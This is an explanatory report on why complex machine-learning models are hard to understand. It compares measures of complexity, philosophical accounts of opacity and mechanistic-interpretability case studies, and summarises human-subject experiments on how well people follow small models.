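# Why more complex models are harder to understand: deep learning, clustering and forecasting compared

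## What are model complexity and opacity?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose details come from data. It takes in some numbers, such as the floor area and age of a house, and returns another, such as an estimated price. *Model complexity* covers several measures of how elaborate that function is, or could have become. People complain of a model's *opacity* when they can look inside it and still cannot say why it gives the outputs it does. Complexity and opacity are different properties, but they are easy to confuse because large models tend to be opaque. Each term also has more than one meaning.

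A simple model of house prices is price = *a* × area + *b*. Area is an *input variable*, a measured quantity that the user supplies. *a* and *b* are *parameters*, which are set by *training* rather than by hand. A training program starts from arbitrary values, compares the resulting prices with what some real houses sold for, and adjusts *a* and *b* to reduce the error. A formula can give the best values directly for a model this small, but a large model needs repeated small adjustments, sometimes for months.

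This report compares models that do three different jobs. A *neural network* learns from examples to make predictions. For instance, it can predict whether an X-ray shows a tumour after training on X-rays that doctors have labelled. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by parameters called weights, adds the products and a further parameter called its bias, and passes on the result, often after replacing it with zero if it is negative.

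A *clustering algorithm* groups unlabelled data, such as the purchase records of a shop's customers. The best-known one, *k*-means, starts with *k* arbitrary centre points, assigns each customer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Its parameters are the coordinates of the centres.

A *forecasting model* predicts future values in a series of measurements from past ones. For example, a utility might use past electricity demand to estimate next week's. Simple exponential smoothing forecasts with a weighted average of past values, and a single parameter sets how quickly the weights shrink as the values get older. Other forecasting models are very large neural networks.

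### Four measures of complexity

The easiest measure of a model's complexity is its number of parameters. The price model has two, and today's language models have billions. The count is a fair guide to how much memory a model needs, but to little else. In their survey *Model Complexity of Deep Learning*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2021) find it of very limited use for neural networks, because these often have far more parameters than their task requires. The count is also a poor way to compare different kinds of model. A decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) is usually measured by its depth and its number of end points, and neither has a counterpart in a network.

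Interactions give a different picture. Two input variables interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. *Functional Decomposition*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook, uses this small formula:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 2 + e^(*x*₁) − *x*₂ + *x*₁·*x*₂

Raising *x*₂ by one changes the output by *x*₁ − 1. The output falls by one if *x*₁ is 0 and rises by two if *x*₁ is 3, so *x*₂ has no single effect. Without the product term at the end, raising *x*₂ by one would always lower the output by one.

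Any prediction function splits in this way into a constant, a curve for each input variable, a surface for each pair, and so on up to a term that involves all of them. With ten input variables there are 45 pairs and 1,024 terms in total. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, avoid computing them all. They add up only the constant and the single-variable curves, and measure how much of the model's behaviour that sum misses:

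interaction strength = Σ(*f* − *f*_additive)² / Σ(*f* − *f*₀)²

Here *f*_additive is the sum without interactions and *f*₀ is the model's average prediction. A score of zero means the curves describe the model completely.

Flexibility is the range of functions that a class of models contains, before training selects one. One standard measure, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can split into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three points but never for four, so their VC dimension is three. Another measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well the class can fit random noise. Hu and colleagues distinguish this *expressive capacity* from the *effective complexity* of the one function that training produces. They illustrate the difference with the quadratic *ax*² + *bx* + *c*. The class contains parabolas, but setting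 *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1 gives the straight line *x* + 1. Expressive capacity is the upper limit of effective complexity over the class, and several studies in their survey found that the effective complexity of trained networks was well below this limit.

The last measure is *description length*, the length of the shortest program that computes the same function as the model. It is also called Kolmogorov complexity. Two networks with different weights have the same description length if they give the same output for every input. No general procedure can calculate description length, so researchers use substitutes.

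Most of those substitutes come from the minimum description length principle, which *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) states as a sum to minimise, |*H*| + |*D*:*H*|. The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the second is the number needed to write down the data using the model. A model that memorises chance patterns in its data makes the second term smaller but the first larger.

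Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, put the idea to work on trained networks. Their practical test is to compress a network until its error has risen by a fixed amount. A network that has memorised its examples uses much of its capacity to store them and breaks early; one that has found a general rule can lose more. The theory behind the test looks at all the parameter settings that produce nearly the same behaviour. If those settings fill a large volume, a rough statement of the parameters is enough, and the cost in bits is

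log(volume of all settings / volume of nearly equivalent settings)

Some weight settings near a trained network's own give almost as low a loss. The local learning coefficient describes how fast the volume of these settings shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. In Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, networks with larger estimated coefficients tended to be harder to compress. When compression meant storing each weight in fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

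That is good evidence that the two substitutes agree, but it does not establish the true description length, since a network might have a much shorter program that no compression scheme finds. How to measure description length is also unsettled. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) argues that earlier work left unclear how to quantify the description length of a trained network itself, and offers an upper bound that researchers can compute from the training run.

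### A million parameters that double a number

The four measures can give completely different results. For example, a network with one input *x*, two layers of 1,000 units, and one output has 1,002,000 weights and 2,001 biases. In this example, the biases are all zero and the weights are as follows.

- In the first layer, half the units have weight 1 and half have weight −1. Because units replace negative results with zero, the first half pass on *x* when it is positive, and the others pass on −*x* when *x* is negative.
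- Each unit in the second layer takes the average of one half minus the average of the other, which restores *x* or −*x*, and again zeroes it if negative.
- The output adds up the second layer with weights of 2/500 and −2/500. The result is *y* = 2*x*, for every *x*.

This model is large by parameter count, with a million weights that are all nonzero and all used in computing its output. It also belongs to a flexible class, because other settings of the same parameters produce jagged curves with hundreds of corners. But it has only one input variable, so there are no interactions between variables, and the shortest program that computes the same function is "multiply by two".

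Real training would leave messier weights. An engineer who trained this network on examples of doubling would get a million irregular numbers, and could read down the list all day without seeing a 2 in it. Plotting the output against the input would reveal the rule in seconds, at least over the range of the examples. (With thousands of input variables there is no such plot, which is part of the difficulty with real networks.)

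Ordinary models show milder versions of the same disagreement. Molnar and colleagues trained several on a data set about superconducting materials with 81 input variables. Linear regression used all 81 and had an interaction strength of zero. A two-level decision tree used only three and scored 0.22, nearly as high as the 0.25 of a random forest, which averages the outputs of many trees. On bicycle-rental data, a random forest scored just 0.06. A two-level tree is about as easy to read as any model, so a high interaction score does not by itself mean that people will struggle to understand a model. The score measures a property of the function and, as its inventors acknowledge, does not account for the form in which the function is presented.

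### Opacity, secrecy and skill

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine "thinks"* distinguished three kinds of opacity. First, a company or government may keep a model secret, as a lender might with its scoring formula. Second, a reader may lack the training to understand code that is public. The third kind remains even when the model is fully published and the reader is an expert. Burrell traced it to a mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and the scale at which humans reason. Disclosure rules can reduce secrecy and education can improve skills, but neither helps with this third kind, which is the subject of this report.

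The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out that Burrell's article never defines opacity as such, and adds that the mismatch is a variant of an older idea from the philosophy of science. Humphreys (2009) gave that idea its standard form in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is *essentially* opaque if the person, given their nature, could not know them all. His example was computer simulation, where the steps are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to reproduce.

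Under this definition, opacity is relative to a particular person. One mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention, and Humphreys allows that what counts as relevant varies with the process. The doubling network is opaque to everyone if every weight is relevant, but a schoolchild can know everything relevant about it if only the rule matters. The definition also sets a very high standard by requiring knowledge of "all" the relevant elements. Humphreys mentions that one could define partial opacity but does not define it.

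The philosopher Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), objected to the emphasis on speed. The simplest sum on a modern computer happens too fast to follow, but anyone can check the record afterwards. Size is what makes checking hopeless, and even a complete check of every step might leave a person unable to say how the steps combine to give the result. She proposed three levels at which someone may or may not understand a computation:

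- *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the program follows. Large climate models often lack it, because programmers have patched them with fixes that make the code run but answer to no scientific principle.
- *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists lacked some of it until members of the Dark Energy Survey compared two standard software packages and found coding errors that nobody had noticed.
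- *Run transparency* is knowing what happened on a particular machine with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and no amount of reading the code will show it.

Creel argues that each level can be present without the others, and neural networks support this. An engineer can have the full code and trace how every unit responds to a given image. The engineer also knows the training algorithm, but has no description of the algorithm that training produced that is more useful than the list of weights.

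Computer scientists have tended to ask what makes a model *transparent*. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that researchers used "interpretable" to mean quite different things, and distinguished three properties. A model has *simulatability* if a person can use the input and parameters to work through every calculation in reasonable time, as with a decision tree with four questions. It has *decomposability* if each part has a plain meaning, as when one node of a tree stands for "diastolic blood pressure over 150". It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand the training procedure. For example, training a linear regression provably reaches a single best solution.

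A model's type does not determine whether it has any of these properties. A linear model with ten thousand input variables is not simulatable, and Lipton argues that very deep trees and long rule lists can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even in a decomposable model, a part with an obvious meaning can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. Creel also sees a problem with simulatability, because following one input to its output does not make the model transparent. The easiest path to follow might be the one that leads straight to an error message.

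*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) gives two narrower definitions that are more useful for comparing models. Both describe failures of functional transparency. A model has *inference-opacity* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, an input leads to its output. It has *training-opacity* if they cannot say how, in general, the training data led to the parameters. Because the definitions specify experts who inspect the model, they exclude opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill. "In general" means that explaining a single case is not enough.

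Søgaard draws a comparison with a doctor who has to justify a cancer diagnosis. The doctor can point to the input ("This patch on the scan looks like a tumour") or to past experience ("Your symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer"). The second kind of answer is hard to give for neural networks, because two copies of the same network, trained on the same data in a different order, will have parameters shaped by different examples. Søgaard traces the two kinds of opacity, one about the input and the other about past experience, to separate causes.

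### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

There are two ways to respond to an opaque model. One is to replace it with an *interpretable model*, one transparent enough that people can see why it produces its outputs by inspecting the model itself. The other is to keep the opaque model and produce a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of its behaviour that a separate method generates after training. This preserves the model's accuracy, but the explanation may not match the model. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which it does.

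To explain why a diagnostic system returned "flu" for one patient, a program called LIME feeds the system many slight variations of the patient's record and fits a small linear model to the outputs. The linear model shows the doctor which symptoms counted for and against flu. As Creel notes, the diagnostic system itself held no such reasons in readable form; it combined hundreds or thousands of tiny weighted factors. The reasons come from the linear model, so they are good only to the extent that it matches the system's outputs for records similar to that patient's.

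Interactions make faithfulness harder to achieve. A common post-hoc method, the partial dependence plot, varies one input variable and draws the average prediction over all cases. In the formula above, the effect of *x*₂ is *x*₁ − 1. In a population where *x*₁ averages 1, that effect averages zero, so the plot for *x*₂ is a flat line. A reader would conclude that *x*₂ does nothing, although it raises the prediction for some people and lowers it for others. When Molnar and colleagues trained three models on the same simulated data, the average curve represented individual cases less well as interactions grew stronger.

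Some explanations are produced without any attempt to match how the model made its decision. Lipton describes a game-playing system in which one model chose the moves and another learned to produce commentary like that of human players. The commentary could be plausible yet unrelated to why the first model chose its moves.

A model can be complex in some respects and still be easy to understand, although according to Molnar and colleagues the literature often equates complexity with a lack of interpretability. For example, a network can have a million parameters and only double its input, and a tree can have strong interactions but only two levels, which makes it easy to follow. It is therefore still unclear which properties of a model make it opaque. People who have to choose a model will be more interested in whether they can avoid that opacity without losing something they wanted, such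 as accuracy.

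## Which properties make a model opaque?

Writers on machine learning give different reasons for opacity, though most of them mention size. For example, Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats the number of parameters as the common cause of opacity in medical models. He adds that many of these models are nonlinear and that their designers have not built medical knowledge into them. Deep neural networks tend to have all the suspect properties at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them matter. Søgaard tried to separate them. He examined five properties that other authors had blamed:

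- *Size*: the network has a very large number of parameters.
- *Continuity*: it calculates with numbers that can take any value, rather than with categories such as "red" and "blue".
- *Nonlinearity*: the same change in an input variable does not always change the output by the same amount.
- *Instrumentality*: the units in its middle, or hidden, layers stand for quantities that nobody has defined.
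- *Incrementality*: training adjusts the parameters after each small batch of examples, so the result can depend on the order of the batches.

Søgaard starts with a small model that everyone finds transparent and adds one property. If the model becomes opaque, that property is sufficient for opacity. Removing one property from a neural network would be a poor test, because the network could stay opaque for other reasons even if that property had contributed to its opacity.

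One of his starting models is a decision tree that sorts coloured blocks. For red blocks it outputs 1 if the block is a cylinder and 0 if it is a box, and for blue blocks it does the opposite. The other is a small Naive Bayes classifier, which weighs the evidence from each input variable separately. Suppose it sorts film reviews, and the word "great" is four times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. Each "great" then multiplies the odds that a review is positive by four. If "boring" is five times as common in negative reviews, each "boring" divides the odds by five. A review that starts at even odds and contains one of each ends up with odds of 4 to 5 of being positive, so it is slightly more likely to be negative.

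This test relies on Søgaard's own judgement of what people would find easy to follow. Experiments on human comprehension provide separate evidence.

### Size

No parameter in a Naive Bayes classifier changes the effect of any other, so many machine-learning researchers would call the model transparent even if it had a billion parameters. To explain a decision, they would go through the parameters one at a time and pick out the few that mattered most.

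Søgaard replies that such a small set may not exist. A positive review of 50 words might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and "these four outweigh these two" is a crude but usable explanation. At the same rate, a text of a million words would contain 80,000 positive words and 40,000 negative ones, far more than anyone can hold in mind. Some problems have a solution that ignores most of the words, but many do not. He concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity, and that a decision tree with millions of nested questions would be opaque for the same reason.

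This conclusion depends on what counts as explaining "in general" why an input leads to an output. One sentence can fully explain the giant classifier in general terms by saying that each word multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Nobody can take in the whole table of amounts, but a user can look up what "boring" does, and the answer holds for every review. The million-parameter network that doubles its input is harder to reconcile with Søgaard's view, since one plot of its output reveals the rule. Size seems to make a model opaque only when the model has no short summary, or when nobody has found one.

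He accepts that such summaries often exist, because engineers can train small models to reproduce much of what very large ones do. But a summary has to be very short to be understandable. Engineers can often delete 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy, yet a network that started with a million would still have 50,000, which he considers clearly too many to understand.

Size does not cause training-opacity. Every parameter in the film-review classifier comes from counting words in the training reviews, and anyone can repeat the count for any one of them, no matter how many parameters the classifier has.

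### Continuity, nonlinearity and hidden variables

Naive Bayes uses continuous probabilities, and the block-sorting tree is nonlinear. Both are transparent when small, so neither continuity nor nonlinearity is enough to make a model opaque. But a deep network applies many nonlinear steps in sequence, which might be much harder to follow than one.

The usual nonlinear step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Søgaard compares it to a tax that applies only above a threshold. To show that a short sequence is manageable, he chains two threshold rules:

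- *f*(*x*) = 3*x* + 4 if *x* is over 30; otherwise *f*(*x*) = *x*.
- *g*(*x*) = 4*f*(*x*) + 3 if *f*(*x*) is over 15; otherwise *g*(*x*) = *x*.

An input of 10 passes neither threshold and stays 10. An input of 20 passes only the threshold of 15 and becomes 83. An input of 40 passes both, becoming 124 and then 499. In general, the output is *x* up to 15, 4*x* + 3 from there to 30, and 4(3*x* + 4) + 3 = 12*x* + 19 above 30. (These are not strictly ReLUs, because the output jumps at each threshold, but ReLUs also switch between straight lines.) This function is about as easy to follow as a small decision tree. A much longer chain would be harder to follow, and Søgaard counts the chain's length as a form of size.

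Søgaard treats hidden variables in a similar way. Mass is the product of volume and density, but a small decision tree that splits on an object's mass is still easy to read. He also points out that people usually consider *k*-means transparent, although its groups have no names. The comparison with mass understates the difficulty with neural networks, since physicists can say what mass is, while a unit in a trained network may respond to several unrelated things because of superposition. Søgaard responds to such worries by arguing that a hidden variable becomes hard to understand only when it combines too many input variables, which again makes size the cause.

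A model's lack of medical knowledge, which Grote adds to the list, does not seem sufficient to make it opaque either. He cites a study of networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays, many of which relied on clues such as text on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A two-question decision tree that used the same clues would be medically unsound, but any doctor could see why.

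### Order-dependent training

Even a network with two parameters can be training-opaque. Training may adjust both parameters thousands of times, using examples in a random order that nobody recorded, and a different order might have led to different values. Søgaard concludes that incremental training makes a model training-opaque unless the procedure is guaranteed to reach the same result in any order. ID5R, which builds a decision tree one example at a time, has such a guarantee.

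The order of training has no effect on inference-opacity, and he supports this with a thought experiment. Networks start with random parameters, so by an extraordinary coincidence a new network could start with exactly the values that another reached after long training. The two would be identical, and therefore equally easy or hard to read, although only one had been trained on any data.

If he is right, some popular remedies will not be enough. Restricting a network's weights to two values removes continuity, and fitting straight lines to its behaviour removes nonlinearity, but the network remains opaque if there are still too many numbers to follow.

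### How 231 parameters can make a million formulas

A parameter count doesn't show how the parameters combine. A network with ten input variables, two hidden layers of ten ReLU units each, and one output has 231 parameters. Each hidden layer has 100 weights and ten biases, and the output has ten weights and one bias. A linear model with 230 input variables and a constant also has 231 parameters.

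In the linear model, each weight has the same effect whatever the input. In the network, each of the 20 hidden units is either on, passing its value forward, or off, passing zero. The output is a linear formula in the ten input variables until a unit switches, which usually changes the formula. There are up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns of on and off units, so the same 231 numbers could produce over a million formulas.

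This is an upper bound. If every unit in the first layer is off, for example, the second layer receives only zeros and has one possible pattern instead of 1,024. The two threshold rules above also produce only three of their four combinations, because any input over 30 passes both. Even so, a reader can't say what one weight does in the network without knowing which other units are on.

In a footnote, Søgaard accepts that depth adds complexity because it creates more interactions. He notes that for some problems, a single hidden layer would need exponentially many parameters, while the number a deeper network needs would grow only in proportion to the size of the problem. He also accepts that one architecture may use a million parameters to express what another expresses with a thousand, but he maintains that size makes each of them opaque. The parameter count is therefore a weak measure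 of how hard a model is to understand, because two networks could compute the same function and be equally baffling despite a thousandfold difference in their counts.

### Rival accounts

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions* (2022), argues that neural networks are opaque in a different way from other models, not just more opaque. A simple linear regression is *fathomable*, meaning that a person can contemplate the whole of it at once. Long rule lists and random forests are too big for that, but they are *intelligible*, because a person can still inspect them piece by piece. Deep networks are only *tractable*, meaning that a person can inspect every calculation but cannot tell from this what each part contributes to the result. Zerilli thinks it is practically impossible to separate the effects of so many interacting inputs. He compares deep networks to processes that the psychologist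 David Marr described in 1977, in which the interaction cannot be described any more simply than by setting out the interaction itself.

Søgaard objects that nonlinearity does not make a model unintelligible. For example, a small Naive Bayes classifier is still easy to understand after adding a rule that reports "confident" if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise, even though the rule makes it nonlinear. This is a weaker objection to Zerilli than it seems, because he says that linear models are intelligible, not that only linear models are. His own list of intelligible models includes random forests, which are nonlinear.

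The other, stronger objection is that a neural network can generally be rewritten as a decision tree, so if the network is unintelligible, an equivalent tree must be too. The tree for the 231-parameter network could have hundreds of thousands of end points. A reader could inspect any branch of it, as Zerilli requires, and still have little idea of what the whole tree does. That supports Søgaard's view that networks and trees do not differ in kind. It also supports Zerilli's view that interactions are a large part of the problem, because they make the tree so big.

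The philosopher Boge also distinguishes *how* a network learns from *what* it has learned, and thinks that only deep networks are opaque in what they have learned. In particle physics, for example, a network given only basic measurements of particle tracks can learn to compute more informative quantities from them, and physicists may not know which ones it uses. Søgaard replies that researchers also call other kinds of model inference-opaque, such as ensembles that combine the outputs of many smaller models. Several other methods share the size, undefined variables and order-dependent training of deep networks. He allows that Boge may have a slightly different kind of opacity in mind, and he sets aside the question of how a network represents the world, where the physics example is most troubling.

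In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) doubts that there is a single scale from transparent to opaque. He examined models that people understand easily and found that the reasons differ. People understand a linear model from the bottom up, by learning how it responds to a change at one point, which is how it responds everywhere. They understand a decision tree from the top down, by seeing how its questions divide the possible inputs into regions. They then read off the output for each region separately, because they cannot infer it from the output in another region.

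After adding two more flexible types of model, he identified four things that affect interpretability:

- the number of input variables
- the size of the model
- how irregular the curve for each single variable is
- how many variables interact, and in how complicated a way

These four properties do not combine into a single score. A small tree is readable even when several variables interact, because it represents the interactions as a sequence of yes-or-no questions. A generalised additive model allows an elaborate curve for each variable but no interactions, while MARS allows interactions but builds them from simple bent lines. Neither of these two is more interpretable than the other in every respect, but neural networks do badly on all four properties.

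Søgaard's article appeared less than three months after Räz's and does not discuss it. The two are partly compatible, because Søgaard asks which properties are sufficient for opacity and Räz asks which ones contribute to it. But Räz's list reveals an imbalance in Søgaard's test. Søgaard adds up to a billion parameters to test size but only one or two thresholds to test nonlinearity. A fairer comparison would add a lot of nonlinearity while keeping the number of parameters small.

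### Can a small model be opaque?

Søgaard found no small, inference-opaque models in the literature and proposes, as a "bold empirical hypothesis", that none exist. He does not claim to have proved that size is the only cause of this opacity.

Repeating a short rule can produce a lot of nonlinearity and make the results hard to predict without making the rule opaque. One such rule replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.3, the results are 0.84, 0.5376 and about 0.994. Starting from 0.300000001 gives almost the same results at first, but after about thirty rounds the two sequences are completely different, so predicting the later values requires very precise arithmetic. The rule is still easy to explain. If we write *x* as sin²*θ*, each round doubles the angle *θ*. It also doubles any error in *θ*, which is why tiny differences grow so quickly.

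A trained network can hide a simple rule too. Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), studied a one-layer transformer, a small relative of today's language models, that had learned to add whole numbers modulo 113. This is like adding on a clock with 113 hours: 100 + 50 is 150, which goes once round the clock and stops at 37. The network has a little over 200,000 parameters, and reading through them does not reveal a method. The researchers applied Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into regular waves, and found that the network relied on waves of five main frequencies. It adds *a* and *b* as follows:

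1. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, such as 2π*ka*/113 for the number *a*, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. Each frequency has its own whole number *k*.
2. It combines the two angles using formulas such as cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so there is no need for a separate step to subtract 113.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it calculates cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 only for the correct answer.
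4. It adds up these scores over the five frequencies. With *k* = 1 alone, an answer that is wrong by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. Using several frequencies widens the gap.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a more obvious design would add lengths along a line, like a slide rule. But there is strong evidence that this network uses circles. When Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of it with the formulas, it performed just as well, and sometimes better.

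This network does not refute Søgaard's hypothesis, because 200,000 parameters is not small by his standards, but it is harder to reconcile with his claim that size is sufficient for opacity. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the procedure as "completely understandable", despite the network's size. It also reports that the network memorised answers during training, and that these interfered with the general method until further training removed them. The number of parameters stayed the same throughout, but a general method has a much shorter description than a store of memorised answers.

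Researchers cannot assume that every network uses the same method for the same task. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), other networks trained on modular addition have learned an algorithm nicknamed "pizza" instead of the "clock" algorithm above, and some run several algorithms in parallel.

Inference-opacity also depends partly on the mathematics that experts use to analyse a network. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime had found waves of every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to a form of Fourier analysis that suits addition but not multiplication. Every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder of some power of 3 after division by 113. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is the remainder of 3⁸, so multiplying 81 by 7 corresponds to adding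 4 and 8 to get 3¹². When the analysis used these exponents, a few clear frequencies appeared. They showed that the network was turning multiplication into addition, so experts could now explain its weights, even though the weights were no simpler than before.

Far smaller networks have proved harder to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection that the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One group finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks take in the list one number at a time and apply the same short update at every step:

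new values = ReLU(*A* × old values + *B* × next number)

*A* and *B* are sets of weights. After the last number, another set of weights turns the values into a score for each position. ARC studied three of these networks closely:

| Parameters | Units | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | wrong about once in 13,000 lists | full |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full |
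| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

The researchers could check every linear formula for the 10-parameter network. But the number of formulas can grow exponentially with the number of steps, which makes checking them all impractical for the largest of the three networks. Its 16 units each switch on or off at each of ten steps, so there are at most 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, a 49-digit number.

ARC explained some of the trained network's units. One holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number exceeds it, if at all. A third holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one. Two more hold a similar gap, but each leaves out one earlier entry when finding the largest number. ARC extended the idea of leaving one entry out to hand-design a 22-unit network that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other 11 units have dense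 connections, and ARC could not match them to the parts of its own design.

ARC sets a higher standard for understanding than Søgaard does. It requires an explanation that lets someone estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, about as precisely as random tests would with the same amount of computation. An expert who knew what every unit did might meet Søgaard's standard but not ARC's. But for the 432-parameter network, ARC had worked out the roles of only five units.

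Whether this is a counterexample depends on what "small" means, and Søgaard gives no number. If 432 parameters is small, his hypothesis looks false, at least until someone explains the remaining units. But if 432 counts as large only because people cannot follow this network, "small" just means "easy to understand" and no evidence could count against the hypothesis. A linear model with 432 parameters would be tedious to read, but every weight would have one fixed effect. This network reuses its weights at each step, performing 2,880 multiplications for a single list, and the effects of those weights depend on which units are on. The number of operations or on-off patterns would therefore be a better guide than the number of parameters to how hard the network is to understand. Neither count would be reliable for every model, though, because the addition network also performs many operations,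 yet its method can be described in four steps.

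## Do people follow a model less well as it grows?

The number of operations may be a better guide than the number of parameters to how hard a model is to understand, but the only way to check is to test people. Researchers have tested people on small models, measuring whether they can predict a model's output, whether they notice its errors, and whether they feel that they understand it. These three outcomes do not always change together.

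Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first three of their four experiments, the model used either two input variables or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its output. The shorter formula was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

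An apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet therefore comes to $840,000. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including those the shorter formula didn't use. For ordinary apartments, the two models gave the same prediction after rounding, so people received identical advice and only the presentation differed.

### Predicting the output

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who could see the two-variable formula were best at predicting its output. Those who saw the eight-variable formula were worst, behind even the people who saw no formula. Both results held in a second experiment, which had 750 new participants and used prices cut to a tenth, closer to those in most of the United States. Showing people a model seems to help them predict its output only if the model is short.

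The formulas differed in more than length, though. The longer one subtracted money for each extra room, to make up for counting bedrooms separately, and this may have puzzled people. Some variables are also easier to understand than others. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) had people rate how easy each variable was to understand and used the ratings to choose which to include in a model, but they have not yet tested whether the resulting explanations help users.

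People can also guess an apartment's price from what they know about housing. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) prevented this by using invented data with variables named *a*, *b* and so on. They recruited 1,000 people and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and reported making a full effort. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a very small neural network.

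The first task was to trace one input through the model to a yes-or-no output. The researchers then changed one input variable slightly and asked for the new output, this time without a worksheet for the calculation. Guessing would be right half the time on each task.

| Model | Traced correctly | Answered "what if" correctly | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
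| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People's answers to "what if" questions about the neural network were statistically no better than guesses. Many people could follow the steps for one input but still not know how a small change to it would affect the output.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that each model performed. The count could vary within one model. In their example decision tree, one input took 17 operations and another took 32. People needed more time as the count rose, and tracing a neural network sometimes took over 30 minutes. But decision trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. They suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only the neural networks had counts that high, so the type of model could have been the cause.

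Some kinds of complexity slow readers more than others. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested this with lists of rules about which foods or medicines to give to aliens, a subject on which nobody had prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually long breaks. Their estimates of the extra time per answer were:

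- about 1 second for each additional line of rules
- about 2 seconds for each additional term in a rule's conclusion
- about 6 seconds for each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that the rules used more than once
- no statistically significant increase when the same condition appeared in more lines

People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions each time than when the rules defined it once, for example as "bad weather", and then reused the name. Looking up a definition may take longer than reading a long line.

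The six-second figure needs some care, because the researchers made every concept necessary for the right answer, while readers could skip lines that did not apply. Part of the difference may therefore reflect how much of the text people had to process, which would fit Slack and colleagues' finding that time rises with the number of operations.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so the participants probably coped with harder rules by slowing down. The longest lists had only ten lines of rules, and slowing down may not be enough to keep people accurate with a much larger model.

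### Noticing errors

The last apartment in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first two experiments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-variable formula gives a price of $1,516,000, which is far too high because extra bathrooms add little value when there is only one bedroom. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not. The number of variables in the formula made little difference.

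This can happen because predicting a model and correcting it require different things. A person has to ignore the number of bedrooms, as the two-variable formula does, to predict the formula's output, but has to consider that number to notice the formula's mistake.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order of the tasks. Participants estimated all the prices before they learned there was a model, and saw their earlier estimate again when they made the final one. This time, people who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the error.

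The researchers suspected two causes. The formula's details may have distracted people from the apartment, and people may have anchored, meaning they stayed close to a number they had already seen. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's output just before giving their own estimate. Those with a formula could work out the model's high prediction, while the others guessed too low, apparently because they expected the model to allow for the odd layout.

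The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-variable model and did not ask participants to guess its output. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the error, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation. Half the participants also saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

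Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the problem to information overload. That seems a strong term for a formula with two variables, which may simply have drawn people's attention to bathrooms and floor area. In either case, the warning helped people notice what they had missed.

### Feeling that one understands

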